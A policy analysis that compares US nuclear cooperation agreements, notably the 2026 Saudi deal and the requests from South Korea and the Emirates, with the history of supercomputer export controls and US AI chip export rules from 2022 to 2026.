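The Emirates asked for protection in case a neighbour got better terms. A minute attached to their agreement says that its terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those given to other countries in the Middle East (Congressional Research Service, 2020). If Washington gives a neighbour better terms, the Emirates can ask for the details and for talks on amending their own agreement. The clause doesn't give them a right to enrich, and Congress would have to review any amendment. Still, it made the Emirati promise not to enrich easier to give. Washington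 could also lose that promise if it made an exception for Saudi Arabia.

Japan got much better terms because it had nearly finished a reprocessing plant at Tokai when President Carter turned American policy against the technology in 1977. After tense negotiations, Washington let the plant run. An agreement that took effect in 1988 gave Japan advance consent to reprocess for 30 years, so it no longer had to ask case by case. That term ended in 2018, and the agreement now continues until either government ends it. Japan owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The nearly nine tonnes kept in Japan is enough for more than a thousand nuclear devices by the IAEA's measure of eight kilograms each. Inspectors account for the plutonium, and Japan has never diverted any, but a country that asked to build up such a stock today would almost certainly be refused.

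South Korea has asked for similar treatment for decades. It is also an American ally, accepts the Additional Protocol and has 26 power reactors, but its record is less reassuring than Japan's. Its government had a weapons programme in the 1970s, and in 2004 it admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77%. Its 1992 promise to do without enrichment and reprocessing also counts against it, although North Korea broke its side of the agreement long ago.

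Under its current agreement with the United States, signed in 2015, South Korea may enrich uranium to below 20% only with written American consent, and it also needs consent to reprocess spent fuel. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026) reports that Seoul wants standing approval for both. After President Lee Jae Myung met Trump in October 2025, the two governments announced that the United States would support "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Until then, Washington had opposed Korean enrichment.

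The first formal talks took place in June 2026, according to Noude's *Nucléaire : Séoul veut le même droit d'enrichir l'uranium que l'Arabie saoudite* (2026). In late October a US official told reporters in Seoul that he saw opportunities for both technologies but that "a lot of issues" remained, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. South Korea therefore had a promise of American support for a plant but still no permission to run one.

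### The Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia negotiated with Washington for more than a decade and refused to rule out enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol, the two commitments American officials most wanted. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman made the Saudi request harder to grant in 2018, when he declared that his country would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. In November 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said there was "no enrichment" in the deal, though the Arms Control Association found it unclear whether he meant a preliminary declaration with Riyadh or the final agreement. In July 2026 Wright and his Saudi counterpart signed an agreement that dropped both American demands.

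The U.S.-Saudi agreement does not give Saudi Arabia permission to enrich uranium. The two governments will first spend two years studying whether a Saudi plant makes commercial sense. After that, enriching uranium covered by the agreement to up to 5% would require both governments to agree in writing. Going up to 20% would require a second study. The United States will not share centrifuge designs, and an American company would probably build and run the plant without giving Saudi Arabia access to the technology. If the first study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may not pursue it alone or with another partner for ten years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why Seoul may not get the Saudi nuclear exception*. It would then be free to do so, according to press reports cited in Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026). Two side letters remain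 confidential.

In place of the Additional Protocol, the two governments wrote a bilateral safeguards agreement that the IAEA would carry out. Inspectors could enter sites of US-Saudi cooperation at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there. Elsewhere they would have only their ordinary rights. If a question arose about an undeclared building, the governments would consult the IAEA about how to resolve it, but the text does not appear to require Saudi Arabia to let inspectors in. These terms protect reasonably well against the misuse of an American plant but do much less to detect a second, secret one, like those Iran and Pakistan built.

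The agreement also fits poorly with the suppliers' 2011 criteria, which Washington spent seven years negotiating. Saudi Arabia has no Additional Protocol and, unlike Argentina and Brazil, no regional inspectorate that could serve in its place. The criteria also require effective export controls, and the administration admits in its own assessment that the kingdom "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". Riyadh has several years to correct that before any centrifuge arrives. It could also sign the protocol but has shown no interest in doing so.

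Supporters argue that Saudi Arabia was going to buy nuclear technology from someone. Jennifer Gordon, a nuclear energy specialist quoted in the Atlantic Council's *What to know about the new US-Saudi nuclear deal*, thinks American involvement gives Washington influence over the programme that it would not have if Russia or China built it. This argument is persuasive for reactors but much weaker for enrichment, because neither Russia nor China has offered Saudi Arabia an enrichment plant, and Russia prefers to sell a reactor together with fuel for its lifetime. In the same collection, Matthew Kroenig, a former Pentagon official who favours closer ties with Riyadh, says the study should conclude in favour of imported fuel. He points out that Washington has refused enrichment technology to "friends and enemies alike".

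In the Saudi agreement, the United States offers to put an enrichment plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state, which it has never done before. Thomas Countryman, who led the American side in the talks with South Korea from 2013 to 2015, told Korea JoongAng Daily that the agreement was the first exception in 50 years, but Japan's advance consent suggests that this is too strong.

The Korea Times' editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) complains that Saudi Arabia got more than South Korea, an ally with a far larger nuclear industry. On paper, the two countries have similar terms: both need written American consent, and neither may go above 20%. But South Korea accepts the stricter inspections that Saudi Arabia refused, and it has reactors that need the fuel. If access depended on a good record or economic need, South Korea would be ahead. The Saudi terms are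 more easily explained by American companies' hopes of selling reactors and Washington's wish to keep Riyadh close during the war with Iran. South Korean officials point to one difference that favours Washington's position: they want to own and operate their plant, while an American company would control the Saudi one.

The effect on Iran may matter more. Trump has suggested that Iran suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years. The Arms Control Association expects Iran to resist both a suspension and the Additional Protocol if Saudi Arabia could have centrifuges on its soil within a few years without adopting the protocol.

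The day after the signing, Trump announced that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, a condition that is not in the text. The agreement takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it and overrides any veto. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), AGSI wrote on 3 December that it expected the agreement to enter into force later that month, but that the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, could still obstruct it. Once the agreement is in force, the Emirates will have a strong case for invoking their equal-terms clause.

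### Fuel guarantees as compensation

Suppliers who ask a country not to enrich uranium have to explain how it would get fuel if someone cut off its supply. The IAEA keeps a reserve for this purpose at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Donors gave $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American foundation, and $10 million from the Emirates. The store opened in 2017 and received its uranium in 2019. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough for the first core of one large reactor.

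To draw on the store, a country must show that exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and that it cannot buy fuel commercially or from another government. It must also have full-scope safeguards. The IAEA must have concluded in its latest annual report that the country has diverted no declared material, and the board must have no pending safeguards dispute with the country. If these conditions are met, the director general can approve the request. The country pays the market price in advance, so that the agency can refill the store, and arranges for a factory to turn the uranium into fuel rods. It may not enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the agency's consent.

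No country is known to have used the IAEA's fuel bank, partly because the commercial market works. The bank is sensible insurance for a state like the Emirates, which has a few reactors and good relations with its suppliers. It would not help Iran, which does not meet the bank's safeguards conditions because the agency currently says it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted no nuclear material. Any government that fears a political cutoff is likely to be in dispute with the IAEA's board when the cutoff comes. The conditions are reasonable, since a bank that supplied any applicant could end up feeding a weapons programme, but they exclude Iran, whose distrust of foreign suppliers did most to revive interest in fuel guarantees.

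The reserve is too small for South Korea, whose 26 reactors use about 500 tonnes of fuel a year and would exhaust it in about two months. According to McGoldrick, countries may also want a national plant for reasons other than security of supply, namely prestige, the demands of an influential nuclear bureaucracy, and the hope of selling enrichment to other countries. The Saudi energy minister said in 2023 that his country planned to make nuclear fuel for export as well as for its own use, and a guaranteed supply of fuel would not meet the export aim.

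## Supercomputer export controls of the 1980s and 1990s

Supercomputers were rare during the Cold War, and American and Japanese companies made nearly all of them. The two governments used a machine's speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to decide who could buy it. Like the TPP measure in today's US chip rules, MTOPS combines the number of operations with the length of the numbers the machine handles.

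### Agreements among the suppliers

Western governments already had a supplier group that dealt with computers, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. Its members in 1984 were the United States, 13 other NATO countries and Japan (The Wall Street Journal, 1984, *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*). They kept a common list of goods, and the group could stop a member from making a sale (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). The Nuclear Suppliers Group has never had that power. In July 1984 CoCom's members tightened their limits on large computers and extended them to software, but lifted controls on many desktop models that anyone could buy in a shop (Getler, 1984, *Allies Agree to Restrict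 Computer Sales to East Bloc*).

CoCom's controls targeted communist countries, so they did not cover sales to India or Israel. In 1984, the United States and Japan made an agreement covering supercomputer sales to other countries. A 1991 White House statement defined a supercomputer as any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The two governments would consult each other before each sale to a country that worried them, such as one outside the NPT, and would either require strict safeguards or refuse the sale.

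The manufacturer's technicians typically ran the computer in a secure building, and the buyer received only the results. This arrangement resembles the sealed enrichment plants that nuclear suppliers favour, but it needs permanent staff at every site, which is affordable only when there are very few machines.

American officials also argued about access to computers that never left the country. According to a declassified CIA record, most agencies wanted to bar citizens of countries on CoCom's target list from using US government-owned supercomputers. The Energy Department and the White House science office said nobody had briefed them on the threat, and they thought the case for a ban was poorly developed.

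### India, the Cray and PARAM

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy a Cray X-MP, one of the fastest American computers, with two processors. American officials feared that Indian scientists would use it for nuclear weapons or missiles, and in 1987 they offered a single-processor version for weather forecasting instead. The machine went to a forecasting centre in New Delhi, where it remained under direct American security until 1994, according to Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*, an article in an Indian magazine. (The magazine later named the refused machine as a Cray Y-MP, in Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998), but Cray did not launch that model until 1988.)

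In 1987, India's government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build the country's own supercomputer. According to an account published by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, a major motive was the delays in obtaining the Cray, along with a belief that Indian engineers could do the job. The target was a gigaflops, or a billion floating-point operations per second. C-DAC had no fast processor of its own, so it planned from the beginning to link many slow ones.

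The result, PARAM, appeared in 1991. It used up to 256 transputers, British processors designed to work together. Each could perform at most about four million floating-point operations per second, compared with roughly 235 million for one Cray processor. The full PARAM therefore had a theoretical peak of about one billion operations per second, about twice that of the two-processor Cray that Washington had refused to sell. A popular claim that it was 28 times as powerful does not fit these figures.

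Peak speed overstates how useful a machine like PARAM is, because its processors spend much of their time waiting for one another and programmers have to rewrite their software to divide up the work. The forecasting centre kept using its Cray for most of the 1990s. Near the end of the decade, Business Standard reported that a version of C-DAC's newer Param 9000 was said to run the weather code twice as well as the centre's Cray, by then a two-processor model. India therefore took about four years to match the peak speed of the machine it had been refused, but probably close to a decade to beat that machine at forecasting.

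American controls applied mainly to complete computers, so C-DAC could buy its processors abroad as ordinary parts. By the mid-1990s it had sold 30 PARAMs, four of them to foreign customers. Cray then returned to the Indian market with better machines and far fewer restrictions. C-DAC's head, Vijay Bhatkar, questioned whether it was wise to let Cray in. Down To Earth quoted another critic who feared that India would neglect its own supercomputer development and then be refused again.

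### The four tiers

CoCom dissolved in 1994 because its members no longer agreed on which countries to control. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, asks members to report sensitive sales but lets each decide which to allow. In October 1995 President Clinton announced a new American system for controlling supercomputer exports, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration put into effect the following January through its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). The system put every country into one of four tiers, similar to the three tiers in the 2025 American rule on AI chips.

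GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, sets out the limits:

| Tier | Countries | What they could buy without an individual licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico and Australia | Any computer |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, most of South-East Asia, Poland and South Africa | Up to 10,000 MTOPS |
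| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and the Arab states not in tier 4 | Up to 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military or weapons-related ones |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Almost nothing |

Officials assigned countries to tiers using six criteria: weapons programmes, membership of non-proliferation agreements, export controls, relations with the United States, UN sanctions and past licensing decisions. The tiers grouped countries quite differently from the NPT. China and Russia, which are nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, shared tier 3 with India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never signed it. Countries could also move up. Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined tier 1 in August 1999, according to the Bureau of Export Administration (1999). The last three had entered NATO that March.

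Tier 3 had separate limits for civilian and military buyers, and the new rules left exporters to tell them apart. Exporters often lacked the information to do so, especially in China, where many state firms had military ties. Russia evaded the rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for Sarov, the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. IBM's subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and paid $8.5 million. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved the computers to a commercial centre. In another case, a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute, and the computer went back to the United States in 1997.

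Congress responded that year by requiring companies to notify the government of any tier 3 sale above 2,000 MTOPS. If officials objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. According to GAO, they seldom objected. From November 1997 to August 1999 the government approved 4,092 computers for sensitive countries, 1,924 of them for China, and required a licence for 141.

The law also required American officials to visit each machine after delivery. They could confirm where a computer was but not what it was calculating, and Energy Department experts told GAO that a user could easily hide the computer's work. China allowed no visits before 1998 and afterwards controlled the schedule. By January 2002 about 700 checks were overdue, although some were for computers that had become too slow to fall under the export controls.

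### Why the limits kept rising

Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush raised the limits seven times between 1993 and 2002. The Bureau of Export Administration published the later increases in *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) and a final rule (2002). The figures below are in MTOPS.

| Announced | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
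|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | No tiers yet; supercomputer threshold raised from 195 to 1,500 | – | – |
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | No limit (merged with tier 1) | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | No limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The final limit was nearly a thousand times the original 195. It had doubled about every ten months, faster than processors were improving.

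Ordinary computers were catching up with the older limits. In 1998 a desktop with a 350-megahertz Pentium II processor rated 408 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), twice the 1992 threshold for a supercomputer. By 2004 most new desktops rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limits, selling one to a Chinese military buyer would have required a licence, and selling one to a Chinese civilian often would have too.

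Buyers could also join small machines into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that engineers had reached about 70,000 MTOPS with readily available parts, when the tier 3 limit was 28,000. One Indian computer centre was advertising its clusters even though it was on a US blacklist of suspected weapons-related buyers. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

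Officials disagreed about how well a cluster could replace a single powerful machine. The State Department thought clustering had made the controls unworkable. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 found that a cluster did not match a single powerful machine, and experts at Los Alamos said that clusters were harder to run than to build. Both views can be right, since some calculations divide easily among many processors and others need constant communication between them. Refusing to sell the large machine still hindered buyers who needed the second kind of calculation.

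Hardware does not fully explain the last increase. The government justified 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only Unisys was making one in May 2002, and that officials had largely relied on what the computer industry told them. The United States also acted alone, while the other Wassenaar members kept their limit at 28,000. In the 1990s, too, Washington had usually been the supplier that wanted looser terms. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) says Washington was still seeking a threshold of 2,000 after settling with Japan on 1,500. While the limit was 1,500, the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against proliferation, urged Tokyo in *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* to resist a Pentagon proposal to raise it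 to 7,000.

### What the limits were for

William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told senators in 1998 that technical progress had overtaken the controls, "like it or not" (Reinsch (1998), in *Testimony of William A. Reinsch*). He was drawing on a widely used argument. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a study for the Commerce and Defense departments, held that sellers could no longer keep track of a model once it had been on open sale for two years. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, added that an export limit on computer speed makes sense only if important military work needs computers above the limit and some country of concern is able to do that work. They therefore saw no limit as worth having if uncontrollable machines become fast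 enough for all such work.

Even a temporary limit could delay access to faster computers, and there is decent evidence that this one did. In 1998 GAO found that Russia had probably never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS. American officials estimated that India's fastest ran at about 2,000 and China's at about 2,500, though China claimed 13,000 for its newest. Japanese companies were selling machines of 20,000 and more. Of the 56 American computers above 13,000 MTOPS exported between January 1996 and September 1997, only one went to a tier 3 country.

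The administration also wanted to use sales records to learn who was buying computers and for what military purposes, but the records were too poor. Some companies listed a reseller as the final user, and one gave the purpose of several machines as "resale".

GAO's main complaint was that the government set the 1996 limits without first assessing what China or India could do with a computer of a given speed. Officials could not explain why they chose 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when their own study had found that computers below 4,000 MTOPS could not be controlled. In 2002, Defense officials said the new limit reflected the market and what they thought they could control. Computers at or below that limit met 98% of the Defense Department's own needs.

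Commerce replied that computing power matters less to a weapons programme than other factors, and a 1998 Energy Department study partly supports this. It found personal computers adequate for a simple first bomb and predicted that faster machines would help most where a country already had data from nuclear tests. By that reasoning, refusing India a Cray could do little to prevent a basic weapon. The study also predicted that China would gain the most, especially under a test ban. In 2001 the department's nuclear weapons agency concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers. A year later an exporter could sell China a 190,000 MTOPS machine, 19 times as fast, without an individual licence, unless the exporter knew of a weapons-related use. Commerce had a fair argument against low limits, but it never showed that such a high limit was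 safe.

By then government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was a poor measure of modern computers. The Wassenaar members adopted a replacement, adjusted peak performance, in December 2005, and the United States followed in April 2006 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies each processor's speed by 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised type that Cray used, and by 0.3 for all others. A cluster of ordinary processors therefore scores a third as much as a vector machine with the same peak speed. This eased the problem of ordinary hardware exceeding the control limit, but the limit still lacked a security justification. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer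 Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's report on the new limit still did not fully meet the law's requirements.

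## United States rules on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The United States resumed controls on computing power in October 2022, starting with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues export licences, required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips there. It reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Over the next four years the government extended licensing to most of the world, abandoned that plan, eased the terms for China and then imposed new terms on several countries that are not its adversaries.

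### From China to Chinese companies

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both a calculation limit, now expressed as 4,800 TPP (total processing performance), and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on the speed of its links to other chips. Link speed matters because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly while they train a large model. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, slowed the links on its two best products but kept their calculation speed the same, and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800.

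In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* dropped the limit on links between chips. It also took account of performance per square millimetre, to stop buyers getting round the performance limit by combining many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell just under the new limits. Its fast memory made it more useful for running models than for training them.

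The ratings below follow from the makers' published speeds for 16-bit calculation.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | Designed for the 2023 limits; licence required from April 2025 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | Allowed in 2022, then denied from late 2023 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 15,800 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case review |
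| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | Same as the H200 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. US law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Practically every factory that can make such chips depends on American machines and design software, so the rule also covers the products of non-American companies. The United States can therefore block AI chip sales by nearly every supplier outside China, whereas nuclear suppliers have to persuade one another to refuse a buyer.

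The 2023 rule also extended licensing to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, mainly to stop chips from reaching China through them. Most of these countries did not face a presumption of denial. The rule also made a change that mattered more later, requiring a licence for any buyer, anywhere, whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese company could no longer lawfully avoid the control by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. Because D:5 is a list of countries under arms embargoes, the requirement also applies to companies from countries that are not considered AI rivals, such as Haiti and the Central African Republic.

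According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the government wanted these controls to keep certain foreign military and intelligence services from using AI for weapons modelling, battlefield decisions and mass surveillance. Unlike the supercomputer limits of the 1990s, the 2022 rule did not distinguish civilian from military buyers, so a Chinese retailer needed the same licence as a weapons laboratory.

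BIS also tried to slow the development of Chinese substitutes. It restricted sales of chipmaking equipment, and in October 2023 it blacklisted two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foreign factories need an American licence to make chips for them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

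### Three groups of countries

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Exceptions removed most of the burden from close allies, much as the 1995 tiers had done for supercomputers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's country groups and its cap on chips.

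| Group | Countries | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and ten EU members | No cap for companies based there |
| Middle | Every country not in the other two groups | 790 million TPP for each country, about 50,000 high-end chips |
| Third | Macau and 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran | Presumption of denial |

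The cap of 50,000 chips covered 2025 to 2027 and was the same for every middle-tier country, so India had the same limit as Malta. A government could double its cap by making certain commitments to the United States. If a country had put all 50,000 chips in one cluster and run them at 40% of their rated speed, it could have completed a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months. The cap would not have stopped a middle-tier country from training a frontier model of that time, but it would have ruled out the far larger clusters that developers were planning for the end of the decade.

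Small purchases did not count toward the cap, but the buyer had to certify that it met the conditions. According to JD Supra, the exporter also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 chips).

Trusted data-centre operators could exceed the cap. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two kinds, universal and national. A universal operator had its headquarters in a first-group country and could build across the middle group under a single authorisation. It had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in the first group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half in the United States. A national operator could come from the middle group, but it needed a separate authorisation for each country and had its own cap, which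 rose to about 320,000 chips by the end of 2027. Both kinds had to meet American security standards and report to BIS.

The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. It required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, unless the developer had published them or the model was less capable than the best one with published weights. A companion provision extended this requirement to weights that a company produced abroad with American chips.

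BIS gave two main reasons for treating friendly countries this way. It argued that every export raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is a vetted company in an allied country with strong controls. It also said that the United States had to keep its lead in AI, and that American developers might need large clusters abroad to do so. The second reason, which has little to do with whether Poland would let chips be diverted to China, explains why Microsoft could expand in Poland more easily than a Polish company could.

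Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the middle group. The European Commission protested at once, calling the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Goods move freely within the EU, so it is hard to see why a chip would be at risk of diversion in Poland but safe in Germany. BIS could answer that it cared most about where the largest clusters were, since they are hard to move across a border. That argument supports a limit on large clusters but doesn't explain why Poland needed one and Spain did not. Washington had moved Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland up to its top tier for supercomputers in 1999, but they were now back in the middle.

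American industry also objected. Nvidia said the rule would weaken American competitiveness, and Microsoft warned that middle countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said, among other reasons, that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The same week, Trump was in Abu Dhabi to announce a giant data-centre campus. For the next 18 months, the United States dealt with many of the middle countries through individual agreements.

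### Easier terms for China

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to be lawful to sell there, and that summer it agreed to grant licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules much further. Since 15 January 2026, officials have reviewed applications to sell China the H200 and other chips below 21,000 TPP case by case. That ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 TPP at which licensing began in 2022. The chips must also have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

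To get case-by-case review, an exporter must certify that:

- sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States;
- the sale breaks none of the rules on military and other prohibited buyers;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use;
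- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment.

It must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The first two conditions mainly protect American supply. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau statement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The argument is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them, and that Nvidia will earn money that might otherwise go to Huawei.

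The 50% limit still allows Chinese customers to buy many chips. If American customers have received a million H200s, Chinese customers may receive half a million, or a third of the combined total. *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl, cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the policy could permit 850,000, which is 17 times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a friendly country such as India or Portugal. Actual deliveries could be lower, since US officials can refuse any application and Beijing can discourage its companies from buying.

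Only sales from the United States to users in China or Macau qualify. Sales to Russia, Iran and the other D:5 countries remain under a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese cloud company might therefore get approval for H200s in Shanghai, but a request for its Kuala Lumpur branch would probably be refused.

Many exporters were unsure whether the restriction on foreign subsidiaries still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS published guidance confirming that it did, and a spokesperson quoted by Tolomia (2026) said the requirement had been in place since 2023. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* blames the Commerce Department for creating an opening when it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Both accounts can be true, because the 2025 rule had rewritten parts of the earlier controls, and Morrison Foerster's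 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that lawyers could not tell which parts survived. Nobody has published how many chips the subsidiaries bought in the year before the guidance, which let data centres keep using those chips.

### The rule of November 2026

In November 2026 the press reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspectors. Days later, on 16 November, BIS announced a rule that took effect on the 19th.

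The rule formally ended the Diffusion Rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it removed the worldwide licence requirement, the trusted-operator scheme for data centres and the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and restored the older licence requirements for the countries covered in 2023. A June 2026 directive had already dealt with AI models separately.

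The Commerce Department then extended its licence requirement for AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had determined that these five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. BIS reviews each application case by case, considering the country's export controls and cooperation with the United States, according to *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (Diario de Pernambuco, 2026). Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only pre-approved entities. Exports to the Emirates had needed licences since 2023, so the exception may matter more to the country than the requirement.

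Buyers in the five countries need no licence if their headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States. The exporter only has to send BIS monthly reports. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo with AI chips without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor has to apply for one and wait. The Diffusion Rule also favoured American operators, but it let a company from Japan or France qualify for universal status. Under the new rule, a Japanese company building in Malaysia is treated like a Malaysian one.

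One argument for this exemption is that it reduces diversion, because the US government can inspect, fine or prosecute an American parent company. The exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over local rivals abroad.

Another part of the rule applies in every country and depends on how the buyer will use the chips. BIS requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS did not claim the power to license chip rental itself, a power that the House of Representatives has tried to give it through the Remote Access Security Act. The exemption for American companies appears to cover only the country licences, so an American-owned data centre in Malaysia would still need a licence for chips that serve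 large Chinese customers.

The limit equals about 750 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. A cluster of that size is too small for a frontier developer but large enough to be useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek says that the main training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or just under two months on its 2,048 H800s. On 750 chips, the same run would take five months, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years. The low threshold gives BIS some margin against customers who divide their work among several data centres. The rule also adds together sites that are networked into a single resource, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings.

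Exporters must ask a data centre who its customers are and who owns them. If it cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use. The control also applies when a customer from another country is training a model for a Chinese company, and when a data centre that bought its chips for another purpose later starts serving Chinese customers on this scale. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content, if someone files a report. So ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could rent any amount of computing power abroad to choose which videos users see, but not to train a chatbot.

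Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that needs no more American chips has less reason to comply, though BIS can also blacklist it.

BIS also claimed that some past arrangements had been illegal. Since 2023 it had required a licence for chips exported "for" a Chinese company. It now says this requirement always covered chips in someone else's data centre if the Chinese company was remotely using more than half of the computing power, and it advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call these claims "contestable". Many people had understood such renting to be lawful, and CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the rule as closing a loophole, but if BIS is right, the loophole was smaller than they thought.

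The rule also makes it harder for companies outside a list of trusted countries to have advanced chips manufactured. A chip designer can qualify for easier treatment if its headquarters is in Taiwan or in one of two country groups made up mainly of American allies. Israel is in neither group, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that lack individual approval.

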